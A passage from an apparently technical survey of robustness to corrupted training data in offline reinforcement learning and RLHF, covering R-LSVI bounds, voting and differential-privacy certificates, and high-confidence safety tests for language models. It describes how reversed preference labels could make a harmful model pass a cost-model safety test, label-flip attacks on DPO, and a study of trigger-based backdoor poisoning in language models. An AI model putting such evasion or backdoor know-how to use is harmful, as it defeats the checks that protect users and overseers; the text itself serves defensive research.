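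The factor d is unusual because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the error in ordinary robust mean estimation need not grow with the number of dimensions. Here the program has to solve many estimation problems from one pool of data, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them by changing only rewards. An accident could have a similar effect if, for example, a faulty device were used only with one rare treatment.

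Once ε reaches about 1/d, the unavoidable loss is comparable to the whole range of returns. With 18,750 combinations, that means corrupting about 0.005% of the records. The Boston sepsis data contain roughly 240,000 steps, so 13 false steps could be enough in the worst case. A designer can reduce d by using features that similar patients share, but the guarantee then depends on those features describing the patients' responses correctly.

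### Learning backwards from the last step

The algorithm, robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI), works as follows:

1. Split the records at random into H groups, one for each step of the treatment.
2. Start with the last step. Use robust regression, which fits a weighted sum to partly false data, to predict the reward from the features.
3. Subtract a penalty from each prediction, larger where there is less evidence, and keep the result within the possible range.
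4. In each state, choose the action with the highest remaining prediction. That prediction becomes the value of the state.
5. Move back one step and predict the reward plus the value of the next state. Repeat until the first step.

Zhang and colleagues assume a regression method with a certain accuracy, citing earlier work in robust statistics, rather than designing one. The random split makes the later steps' values independent of the records used for the current step. The proof relies on this independence, but they say practical versions can skip the split.

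With full coverage, the penalty can be zero. Given unlimited data, the loss is then at most of order

(σ + H) H² ε / ξ,

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. If coverage is as even as possible and σ is no larger than H, this becomes H³dε. It matches the lower bound in d and ε but is H² times larger, a factor of 324 for an 18-step sepsis record. The proof seems to need one factor of H fewer, as long as the random split spreads the false records evenly among the groups. That would reduce the gap to a factor of 18.

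Under full coverage, R-LSVI does not need ε as an input if its regression method does not. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a confidence interval for a mean has to allow for the largest plausible ε. The learned policy will be good if few records are false, but the user cannot tell from the data how good it is.

With single-policy coverage, the penalty is essential, and its size depends on ε. In a table it is proportional to H√(ε / share), where the share is the combination's part of the data. Take ε = 1% and ignore constant factors. The penalty is then a fifth of the full range of returns for a combination with 25% of the records, and the full range for one with 1%. The loss that remains with unlimited data is at most of order

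H²d√(κε),

again for moderate noise. The comparison can be with any policy that the data cover, so if the best policy of all is missing from the data, R-LSVI still competes with the best one that is present.

Because of the square root, halving this loss requires a quarter as many false records.

Zhang and colleagues compared their penalty with an earlier one proportional to ε / share, in a simulation with three features, a million records and ε = 1%. With good coverage, the earlier penalty was close to the largest error the false records could cause, but it grew rapidly as coverage worsened. Their own penalty stayed moderate at every level of coverage but was larger than necessary when coverage was good. They suggest that closing the gap would require a new penalty.

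### When coverage is partial and ε is unknown

Suppose doctors gave drug A to 1% of patients, all of whom recovered, and drug B to the rest, half of whom recovered. Either A always works, or it never works and 1% of the records are false. A program whose loss shrinks to zero on clean data must choose A, because the data may be clean. If the data are corrupted, everyone gets a useless drug, and the recovery rate is 0.5 lower than it would have been with B.

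Zhang and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that, without full coverage, no algorithm can do well on both clean and corrupted data unless it is told which it has. In the corrupted case, the good policy is to give B, which makes up 99% of the data, so poor coverage of that policy does not explain the failure.

Telling the program that up to 1% of the records may be false prevents this mistake, but the penalty for A then covers the whole range, so the program chooses B and loses 0.5 if A works. A program that could treat new patients would try A more often, so this impossibility result does not carry over to learning by trial and error.

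### What later work has changed

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the linear model with a much wider class that includes neural networks. It measures corruption by its total size ζ instead of the number of false records. In the linear case, corruption adds a loss of order dζ/n for n trajectories, which is proportional to the average corruption ζ/n, as in the lower bound. The algorithm, which requires the user to know ζ, gives less weight to records that few others resemble. This limits the influence of rare false records, much as clipping does.

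Their result does not fully close the gap that Zhang and colleagues left. It assumes that the adversary changes the reward and next state during data collection, after the action is chosen, and cannot rewrite finished records. The loss also depends on how well the data cover the features. Ye and colleagues call their assumption single-policy coverage, but later authors classify it as full coverage. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, still say that a loss proportional to ε is achievable only with full coverage, and that the rate is otherwise √ε. The same issue arises when human preferences are corrupted, and *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses R-LSVI as a component.

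Another approach, used in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024), is to learn an explicit model of how states follow one another. The paper assumes full coverage and known rewards, and the corruption term in its guarantee is within a factor of about H of its lower bound. The adversary can change the probabilities of next states but cannot make an impossible transition occur.

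R-LSVI's guarantees need far more records than features. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies the case with more features than records, where only s of the d features matter but nobody knows which. The adversary may corrupt a share ε of whole trajectories. With full coverage, the remaining loss is of order H³s√ε/ξ, which depends on d only logarithmically.

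The sparse bound is not always lower than the bound of Zhang and colleagues, which is proportional to ε√d when features are scaled as in their paper. For 10,000 features and ε = 1%, the sparse bound is lower only if fewer than ten features matter, ignoring constants. Its main advantage is that it still applies when records are scarce. Tran and colleagues suspect that better regression methods could reduce s√ε to √(sε).

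With single-policy coverage, adding sparsity to R-LSVI can make its guarantee useless, because the penalty has to be large enough for every possible choice of relevant features, in every state. An actor-critic method avoids this. It fixes a policy, makes a cautious estimate of its value from the starting state, improves the policy and repeats. The estimate has to be cautious only for the policy being evaluated. The loss is of order H³√(κsε) with a regression method that is too slow for large problems, and H³√(κs) ε^(1/4) with a fast one. At ε = 1%, the factor that depends on ε is 0.1 with the slow method and 0.32 with the fast one. Even with the fast regression method, one step of the algorithm has no known efficient solution.

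**Learning from a stream of data.** Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each state. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, adapt it to Huber's model, where some rewards are false but the states and actions are correct. Their algorithm takes a trimmed mean of the rewards for each state-action pair and discards the mean if it falls outside a plausible range.

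With enough data, the error in the estimates is at most of order σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)). Here ε is the share of the data that is corrupted, σ limits the spread of the true rewards, λ is the share of steps spent on the rarest combination of state and action, and γ is the discount applied to future rewards. The lower bound on the error is the same but without λ, so if the rarest combination makes up 1% of the data, the two bounds differ by a factor of 100.

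Maity and Mitra attribute the factor to how easily rare combinations can be poisoned, but the adversary in their model cannot choose where the false rewards fall. The expected share of false rewards is the same for every combination, so the factor may come from the method of proof. The same restriction explains why their lower bound has nothing like Zhang and colleagues' factor of d.

The √ε in this setting is unavoidable because the true rewards may include rare, extreme values. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) proves this by adapting the argument used for estimating a mean, in which false records make two different distributions look identical. Maity and Mitra point out that if the true rewards have no noise, a median recovers them exactly and the corruption term disappears.

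The table compares how the corruption terms depend on ε and on the size of the problem. It leaves out H, constants and logarithms.

| Result | Coverage | Corruption term | Must the user know the amount of corruption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, lower bound | Any | dε | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, R-LSVI | Full | ε/ξ | No, if the regression method does not |
| Zhang and colleagues, R-LSVI | Single policy | d√(κε) | Yes |
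| Ye and colleagues, linear case | Disputed | dζ/n | Yes |
| Tran and colleagues | Full | s√ε/ξ | – |
| Tran and colleagues, slow regression | Single policy | √(κsε) | Yes |
| Tran and colleagues, fast regression | Single policy | √(κs) ε^(1/4) | Yes |
| Maity and Mitra, error in estimates | Every combination visited | √ε/λ | An upper limit |

The rows are not a ranking, because the adversaries have different powers and the features have different scales.

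### Benchmarks with 30% of the data corrupted

Experimenters often corrupt far more data than these theorems allow. At ε = 30%, dε exceeds 1 with four features, so a worst-case guarantee is impossible for any realistic problem. Neural networks can still learn something useful from such data because the attacks in these experiments are much weaker than the worst case.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for network settings where small changes do little harm. They added it to implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard algorithm, and to RIQL, a version of IQL designed for corrupted data. They corrupted 30% of the data for three simulated robots, changing either the recorded states alone or the states, actions and rewards. The table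 shows average scores over both kinds of corruption and all three robots, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Corruption | IQL | IQL with the new training | RIQL | RIQL with the new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

Scores fell in 4 of the 24 comparisons, all of them with RIQL, although Xu and Chen say the method improves performance consistently. In one, the score fell from 60.4 to 49.8. Almost half of IQL's average gain under adversarial corruption comes from a single task, where the score rose from 16 to 55 with a standard deviation of 28 over only three runs. Xu and Chen also chose the method's main setting separately for each robot, algorithm and type of attack. A hospital with only corrupted records could not try several settings on patients to choose one.

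The adversarial edits were designed to mislead a separately trained baseline program, and an attacker who knew about RIQL might do more damage. RIQL scored higher under adversarial corruption than under random corruption, so this attack was probably far from the strongest possible.

Other experiments also show that results depend on the task and the attack. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions in two simulated tasks with random ones. Its method did best at every level in a task with a cube. In a maze, it did best only at 40%, and another method, ReBRAC, did better at 20% and 30%.

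He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, studied programs that keep learning after deployment from records that are also corrupted. They found that corruption makes a policy spread small probabilities over many poor actions, which wastes its exploration. Correcting for this improved performance by about 13.6% over their baseline. Such experiments are evidence that a defence works against the attacks tried, but they don't establish a limit on the damage a different attack could do.

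### A small loss can still be unsafe

Suppose the old policy has a performance of 0.78, the best possible policy has 0.90, and a theorem guarantees that the learned policy falls short of the best by at most 0.15. The program may then return a policy with a performance of 0.75, which satisfies the theorem but is worse than the old policy. A high-confidence algorithm could keep the old policy instead. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound therefore limits how much a program can learn but does not rule out safety.

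The guarantee also applies when the learned policy is compared with the old one. The data cover the old policy perfectly, so κ is 1, but the theorem still allows the learned policy to be worse than the old one by an amount of order H²d√ε, however much data there are.

R-LSVI could be used to build a safety test. If its penalties are large enough, its estimate of the learned policy's value is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. A user could therefore return the policy only when this estimate is at least J(π_b). The test would not need a separate dataset, because the penalties are valid for every state and action at once. But Zhang and colleagues do not specify the constants, so the user would first have to work out their values.

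The penalties would also be large. In the earlier example, doctors give a drug at 30% of steps and the new policy would give it at 50%. If 1% of steps are false and returns are scaled from 0 to 1, the penalties over 18 steps add up to about 2.7, ignoring constants and treating all patients as in the same state. This is more than the largest possible return, so the test would reject every policy. A test based on importance weights would do no better, since about 17% of the trajectories would contain an error and the floor on its loss would be about 2.

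Penalties have an advantage in longer treatments because they grow only in proportion to the number of steps. With 50 steps and one false step in a million, they total about 0.08, while the floor for importance weights is about 0.6. But dividing the patients into 100 equally common states would make the penalties ten times larger and cancel that advantage.

The penalties are also valid only if the recorded state contains everything relevant, which is doubtful for sepsis records divided into 4-hour steps. A more cautious approach is to use R-LSVI to learn a candidate policy from the training set, then run a safety test on separate data, with a deduction for false records. The safety guarantee would then not depend on the linear model.

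## Certificates that count how many bad trajectories a policy can withstand

A certificate is a number k, computed after training, such that changing up to k training trajectories could not have altered the policy's choice in a given state, or could not have pushed its return below a stated level. Guarantees like R-LSVI's hold for every problem of a certain kind, but they leave out constants, so they cannot give such a number for a particular trained policy. Computing a certificate does not require assuming a linear process, and it works with neural networks.

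### Training on separate parts and voting

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, gave the first certificates of this kind for policies learned from records. They adapted a voting method from classification:

1. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of u parts.
2. A learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each part.
3. In each state the u policies vote, and the combined policy takes the action with the most votes.

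The rule assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory's contents. For video games, it adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory and takes the remainder after dividing by u. Adding or deleting a trajectory therefore affects only one part and at most one vote. If trajectories were instead assigned in order, one extra trajectory at the start would move all the later ones to different parts and could change every policy.

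Suppose 50 policies vote on a dose, and 35 choose the low dose and 15 the high dose. Each vote that an attacker switches narrows the gap of 20 by two, so ten switches produce a tie. If ties go to the low dose, the choice withstands ten bad trajectories. If they go to the high dose, it withstands nine. With v₁ votes for the winner and v₂ for the runner-up, the certificate is

k = (v₁ − v₂) / 2, rounded down,

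where the runner-up gets one extra vote if it would win a tie.

Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the original is removed from one part of the training data and the false one may be added to another. A certificate that tolerates ten changes therefore covers only five replacements. This lower number is the relevant one for most hospital errors, which usually overwrite true entries.

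The user can compute the certificate from data that are already corrupted. If the certificate covers any ten changes to the data in hand, and the clean data differ from them by at most ten changes, then the clean data would have led to the same choice. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, make the same point about voting certificates for language models.

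### Results in two games and a driving simulator

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, on Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play, and on a driving simulator called Highway. These are their results with deep Q-learning (DQN), a standard algorithm:

| Environment | Reward, one ordinary policy | Reward, vote of 50 | Average certificate, 30 parts | Average certificate, 50 parts |
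|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 16.8 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

The ordinary policy's score in Breakout varied so much between runs that the drop from 97.6 to 60.3 could be chance. The certificates differ more clearly between the two games. In Freeway, the right move is nearly always to go forward, and the average certificate of 16.8 corresponds to a vote of about 42 to 8. Breakout requires frequent changes of direction, and the winning action led by only four or five votes on average.

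An average certificate does not protect a whole run, because an attacker needs only one important state where the vote is close. Wu and colleagues tried to widen the margin in close votes by adding up the votes from the last few states. In their example, six policies split three to three in the current state, so a single bad trajectory can change the choice. Over the last seven states the count is 36 to 6, so the choice can withstand two bad trajectories.

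Counting votes over several states works only if the best action rarely changes. Using four states raised the average certificate in Freeway from 16.8 to 17.2. In Highway, it lowered the certificate from 7.2 to 6.3 and cut the reward from 29.1 to 13.4, since the car could no longer react quickly to traffic.

### Why the certificates cover so few trajectories

Even a unanimous vote of u policies withstands at most u/2 bad trajectories. With 50 parts, the largest possible certificate is therefore 25 trajectories, about 0.02% of the 121,892 in the Freeway data. That may be enough for a one-off fault.

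Certifying against a persistent fault is much harder. Withstanding corruption in a share ε of N trajectories requires splitting the data into at least 2εN parts, which leaves at most 1/(2ε) trajectories for training each policy. At ε = 1%, each policy gets at most 50 trajectories, however large the data set. If 17% of full-length sepsis records contain an error, each policy would have to learn from the records of two patients.

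Splitting hospital data into even 50 parts would leave little for training each policy. The 17,083 Boston sepsis admissions would give each policy about 340 admissions. To reach the AI Clinician's minimum of five occurrences in a typical part, a transition would have to occur about 250 times in the full data.

### A certificate for total reward

Wu and colleagues bound the total reward by searching through every sequence of actions an attacker could make the combined policy take. At each state, they list the actions that could win the vote after k changes and follow each one to the next state. The certificate is the lowest total reward on any path.

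A vote of 35 to 15 leaves only one possible action when k = 5, but when k = 11 both actions are possible and the path splits in two. Twenty such states produce over a million paths, so Wu and colleagues had to shorten the games to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. Even without corruption, the combined policy scored only 4 points in the shortened Freeway games and 2 in the shortened Breakout games. In Highway, the search covered the full 30 steps.

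The search also needs a simulator in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Wu and colleagues suggest handling random outcomes by trying each action many times and recording the likely results, but a hospital cannot return a patient to an earlier state and try another dose.

### Limiting the effect of each trajectory

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search by using *differential privacy*, a property meant to protect the people whose records are in a data set. The learning algorithm adds random noise during training, so it can return different policies from the same data. It is differentially private if, for any data sets D and D′ that differ in one trajectory and any set S of policies,

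Pr( a(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^η Pr( a(D′) ∈ S ) + τ.

Here η is the privacy loss and τ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. When both are small, it is hard to tell from the policy whether a particular patient's record was in the data, so a false record cannot have had much effect on the policy.

The certificate is simplest when τ = 0. If k trajectories differ, the factor e^η applies k times. The chance that the return exceeds any given level can then fall by at most a factor of e^(kη). For returns between 0 and 1, adding up these chances over all levels gives the expected return, so

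J(policy from corrupted data) ≥ e^(−kη) J(policy from clean data),

where both sides average over the training noise. With η = 0.01, it takes at least 69 bad trajectories to halve the expected return. With η = 1, a single one could reduce it by 63%.

To achieve this privacy, the algorithm samples trajectories at random in each training round and computes how each would change the neural network. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, then averages the changes and adds noise.

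Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different noise and use their votes to estimate how likely the algorithm is to choose each action. Each policy can learn from all the data, so training more policies makes the estimate more precise without reducing the data for each. A fair coin lands heads at least 35 times in 50 about once in 300 attempts, and Liu and colleagues allow an error rate of only one in 1,000. A vote of 35 to 15 is therefore too close to certify anything under their method, although it withstands nine or ten changes under COPA. With two actions and η = 0.01, a unanimous vote would withstand about 90 changes under their method.

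### Comparing the two methods

Liu and colleagues report that their Freeway policy keeps at least half its reward with up to 7.17% of the trajectories corrupted, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The percentages exaggerate the difference because the data sets differ in size. The newer work used 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them. COPA's 0.008% would be less than one trajectory in that data set, so it must refer to the original 121,892 trajectories, where it is about ten. The guarantee therefore covers about seven times as many corrupted trajectories as COPA's. The two bounds also apply to different rewards, since COPA's is for one shortened run and the newer one is for an average over full games.

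For single choices the comparison is more direct. Liu and colleagues ran both methods with DQN and picked noise levels that gave similar rewards on clean data:

| Game | Method | Reward | Average certificate | Largest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Freeway | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |

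The fivefold improvement that Liu and colleagues claim describes the largest certificates. In Breakout the average improved by only about 15%.

Noise lowers the reward. Without noise, the reward was 20.1 in Freeway and 385 in Breakout. At the highest noise level in Breakout, the average certificate rose to 16.9, but the reward fell to 268. With another learning algorithm, C51, the same noise cut the reward from 389 to 103.

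The method for adding up privacy loss over thousands of training rounds matters even more. The figures in the table are based on Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average of the ratio between the two probabilities and gives a tighter total. At the same noise level, the average Freeway certificate was 58.7 with Rényi differential privacy but only 0.7 with the definition above.

Liu and colleagues also attacked their own method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Reversing the rewards in 10% of the 2,000 trajectories lowered the average score from 87 to 68, while the certificate guaranteed 49. With 20% reversed, the score was 61 and the guarantee was 23. The gap between score and guarantee may come from a conservative certificate, a weak attack or both.

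The reward certificate starts from the policy's performance, which Liu and colleagues measured by playing 500 games, ten with each of the 50 policies. Their formula subtracts a margin of about 0.09 to allow for chance, on a scale from 0 to 1. This assumes that the 500 results are independent, but the ten games played with each policy share the same training noise. With only 50 independent results, the margin would be about 0.28. In a hospital, measuring performance this way would mean treating patients with an untested policy.

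### Work from 2026

COPA assumes that one bad trajectory is enough to take over a policy. For classifiers, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many false labels each one can withstand, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. Suppose ten classifiers vote seven to three and ties go to the original winner. An attacker must switch three of the seven votes to change the result, so the usual certificate is two false labels. If switching any of the seven takes at least 20 false labels, the attacker needs at least 60, and the certificate rises to 59.

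On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, splitting the data into ten parts with this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more false labels, in the median, than splitting it into 1,000 parts without it. Using fewer parts leaves more data for each classifier, which hospital records would need. But the method covers only false labels, and a false trajectory can also contain false states and actions. The exact version of the method applies to infinitely wide networks. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies ordinary training without splitting the data.

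Ghitu and Wicker extend voting to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As in COPA's search, an early change can alter everything that follows. They also count how many false records are needed to produce a particular harmful output, which can be more than are needed to change the output at all. They certify a model's calls to outside software against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data, but running many models for each answer is slow.

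Some reinforcement-learning certificates address problems other than corrupted training data. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), for example, deals with false observations that a policy receives while in use.

### A stable policy can be harmful

A certificate for single choices shows that a few bad trajectories did not determine what the policy does, but not that the policy is safe. The certificate is as large as it can be if all 50 policies recommend the high dose, even in the ward where that dose is harmful. Similarly, a policy that ignored the data would withstand any number of false records.

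If all the parts share an error, such as the distortion from 4-hour steps, the policies can all learn the same mistake and vote for it almost unanimously.

The reward certificates provide evidence about performance, but only because the researchers could run the policies in a simulator. Hospitals need a safety test because they usually have no simulator they can trust.

### Joining a certificate to a safety test

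A certificate for the candidate policy adds little to a sound safety test, which already guards against false training records. The certificate would help most when the test does not raise its passing threshold to allow for corruption, because it would show that a few false records had not changed the candidate's choices.

False records in the test set need separate protection, which a differentially private test could provide. With τ = 0, k false trajectories can multiply the chance of accepting a bad policy by at most e^(kη). If that chance is δ = 0.01 on clean data and η = 0.032, it would stay below 5% with up to 50 false trajectories.

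Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues build such a test, but the ward example gives a rough idea of how many patients it would need. One way to make the test private is to add random noise to the lower bound before comparing it with the doctors' performance. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of the heaviest possible trajectory, and the test must subtract a further margin to allow for the noise. In the version of the ward where the high dose helps, this test would need roughly 7,300 patients to typically accept the new policy. The test that deducts εc from the bound needs about 3,000 for the same 50 false records and the same 5% limit. For longer treatments, both tests would need a cap on the weighted returns.

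## Language models trained with a high-confidence safety test

Researchers who train chatbots treat a language model as a policy. The state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole response, so each episode has only one decision. Unlike a hospital, a developer can safely try a new policy before release by having the model answer test prompts, so the safety test needs no importance weights. Scoring the responses is harder, because the data do not include a measured outcome such as survival.

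In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier, Thomas and colleagues adapted the Seldonian scheme, which Thomas helped devise, to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses scores learned from human judgements.

### A reward model and a cost model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate model learns to give each response a score r that predicts these choices. For a prompt x and responses y and y′, the usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is

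Pr( people prefer y to y′ ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)) ).

If y scores 2 points higher than y′, people should prefer y 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write responses with high scores.

A single score mixes helpfulness with safety, so an earlier method, Safe RLHF, collects separate judgements of the two. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model C for harmfulness, then maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below zero. Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the final model meets this limit.

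HC-RLHF adds a cautious candidate step and a safety test. While training the candidate, it requires the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay below a limit τ, usually zero. The multiple is larger than the test itself requires, to make the candidate more likely to pass. The candidate then answers m held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. With C̄ as their average cost and s as their standard deviation, the upper confidence bound is

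U = C̄ + t s / √m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m. The candidate passes if U is low enough. The published pseudocode compares U with zero instead of τ, so it matches the theorem only when τ is zero.

### Thirty trials without a failure

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, on a public set of comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. They set δ to 0.1 and used 4,000 records for the safety test.

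To measure the failure rate, they ran 30 trials with the smallest model, each with 1,000 training records drawn by bootstrapping. All 30 candidates passed the test and were safe according to the cost model on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support a δ of 10%. But because none of the candidates were unsafe, the trials are evidence that the candidate step works and provide little evidence about the test.

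In another experiment, with LLaMA3.2-3B and a single trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met them all. Safe RLHF failed the two strictest.

These results all depend on the learned cost model. As a separate check, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini compare the LLaMA versions' responses to 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF less harmful than Safe RLHF on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally harmful, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

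### False costs in the safety test

False data could enter through the held-out prompts, the recorded costs or the human labels behind the cost model. Suppose the designer scales costs to lie between 0 and 1 and sets the limit at 0.5. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version of the test based on Hoeffding's inequality. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, its margin is

√( ln(10) / 8,000 ) ≈ 0.017.

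An attacker who changes a share ε of the costs from 1 to 0 lowers the average by ε. If the true average cost is μ, the candidate typically passes once

μ − ε + 0.017 ≤ 0.5.

| True average cost | False costs needed | Share of the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.50 | 68 | 1.7% |
| 0.55 | 268 | 6.7% |
| 0.60 | 468 | 11.7% |
| 0.70 | 868 | 21.7% |

A borderline model can be accepted if 1.7% of the costs are false. This is no harder than getting a bad policy accepted under importance sampling, where false records had to make up 3.2% of a smaller data set. However, under importance sampling that 3.2% could get even the worst possible policy accepted. Here each false cost moves the average by at most 1/4,000, so 1.7% is enough only for a model that barely exceeds the limit.

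Adding ε to the upper bound restores the guarantee. At ε = 1%, this raises the bound by only a hundredth of the scale, whereas the same share of false trajectories in 18-step sepsis records could require a correction of about half the scale.

An attacker who controls only the prompts cannot set the costs directly but can replace difficult prompts with harmless ones. The same deduction covers this attack, provided the costs have a limited range.

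A cost model's raw scores have no fixed range, and capping them is risky. Capping high costs, unlike capping high returns, makes the language model look safer because it hides how bad the worst responses are.

### False labels behind the cost model

The theorem behind HC-RLHF limits the chance of returning a model whose average cost, as measured by the learned model C, is too high. It assumes that the test records are independent, that their average cost is normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common after release or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. The theorem needs no assumption about the human labels because it covers only the cost measured by C, not what people would consider harmful.

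False labels can therefore make a harmful model pass without violating the theorem. Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1, a harmless one has a cost of 0, and the limit on the average cost is 5%. A candidate gives harmful answers to 8% of prompts, including all questions about drug overdoses, which make up 5% of prompts. An attacker has altered the comparisons about overdoses so that the cost model scores those answers as harmless. The measured average is 3%, and the Hoeffding test accepts the candidate about 87% of the time with 4,000 prompts and almost always with 10,000.

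The attack may require few false labels. If overdoses also make up 5% of the comparisons, and the cost model learns about overdoses only from those comparisons, the attacker has to reverse the labels on just over half of them, or about 2.5% of all comparisons. Keeping the test prompts separate does not help, because the same cost model scores the responses in both training and testing. Training also favours responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless.

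This last problem can occur without an attacker. Chittepu and colleagues note that when a program optimises a learned reward too strongly, the score can rise while the real quality of its responses falls. A learned cost could be misleading in the same way.

The zero point of the cost scale is also uncertain. Adding 5 to every cost leaves the differences between costs unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine which cost separates harmful from harmless responses. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so even with perfectly accurate comparisons, an average cost below zero does not necessarily mean that the responses are acceptable.

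One remedy would be to have people judge the candidate's responses to the held-out prompts directly, so that a false judgement would affect only one test record. This would take a lot of labour, because each new candidate would need fresh judgements. With 300 judgements, the margin would be about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reducing it to 0.017 would take about 4,000.

### Learning from corrupted comparisons

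Another approach makes the learning step itself resistant to false labels. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* considers an attacker who inspects the comparisons and changes the preferences, the trajectories or both in a share ε of them.

The method first filters out outlying trajectories, because the next step handles only false preferences. It then fits a reward model, drops the fraction ε of comparisons that the model predicts worst, refits the model to the rest and repeats. Finally, a robust reinforcement-learning algorithm learns a policy from the estimated rewards.

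Dropping the worst-fitting comparisons would not help in the overdose example, because most comparisons about overdoses are false. The true ones would fit worst, so the method would drop them. The full-coverage theorem excludes such cases by requiring the data to cover every feature direction well enough relative to ε.

Nika and colleagues extended this work in 2026 to several agents, each with its own preferences. They measure loss by the Nash gap, which adds up how much each agent could gain by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. The table shows how the loss depends on ε when data are plentiful, ignoring all other factors.

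| Agents | What the data cover | Growth of the loss | Value at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Every direction in the features | ε e^√ln(1/ε) | 0.09 |
| One | Comparisons with one good policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| One | A good policy's average features, under a stricter condition | √ε | 0.10 |
| Several | Every direction in the features | Nearly ε | – |
| Several | An equilibrium and each agent's departures from it | √ε | 0.10 |

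The rate in the first row is nearly proportional to ε when ε is very small, but it is better than √ε only when ε is below about 1.8%. The method behind the second row is also slow. With ten features and ε = 1%, the limit on the number of times it must run the underlying algorithm is on the order of 10¹¹ or more.

Both papers assume that rewards and state changes are linear in known features and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The user must supply ε. With several agents, computing the equilibrium is impractical, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster method that finds a weaker kind of equilibrium, with the same √ε rate. The single-agent paper leaves the effect on real language models open. As with R-LSVI, a small loss does not ensure that the learned policy is safe.

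Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study an attacker who reverses at most k of N comparisons. They show that for log-linear policies, a simple class, reversing a comparison changes its contribution to each training step by a fixed amount. The defender can therefore calculate in advance which k comparisons could do the most damage if reversed, and remove them whether or not they were actually reversed.

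The resulting limits on the error in each training step are roughly proportional to k/N. As with Panacea, the user has to supply k, and setting it too high wastes good data.

In an experiment, the researchers reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons. When the attack targeted the comparisons with the greatest potential effect, removal cut the distance between the learned policy and the one learned on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack meant to produce a particular policy, adding removal to a penalty on large changes reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118.

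### A share or a number

All these guarantees for preference learning depend on the share of false comparisons, but a small share of a large dataset can still be a large number of comparisons. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied the difference between share and number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

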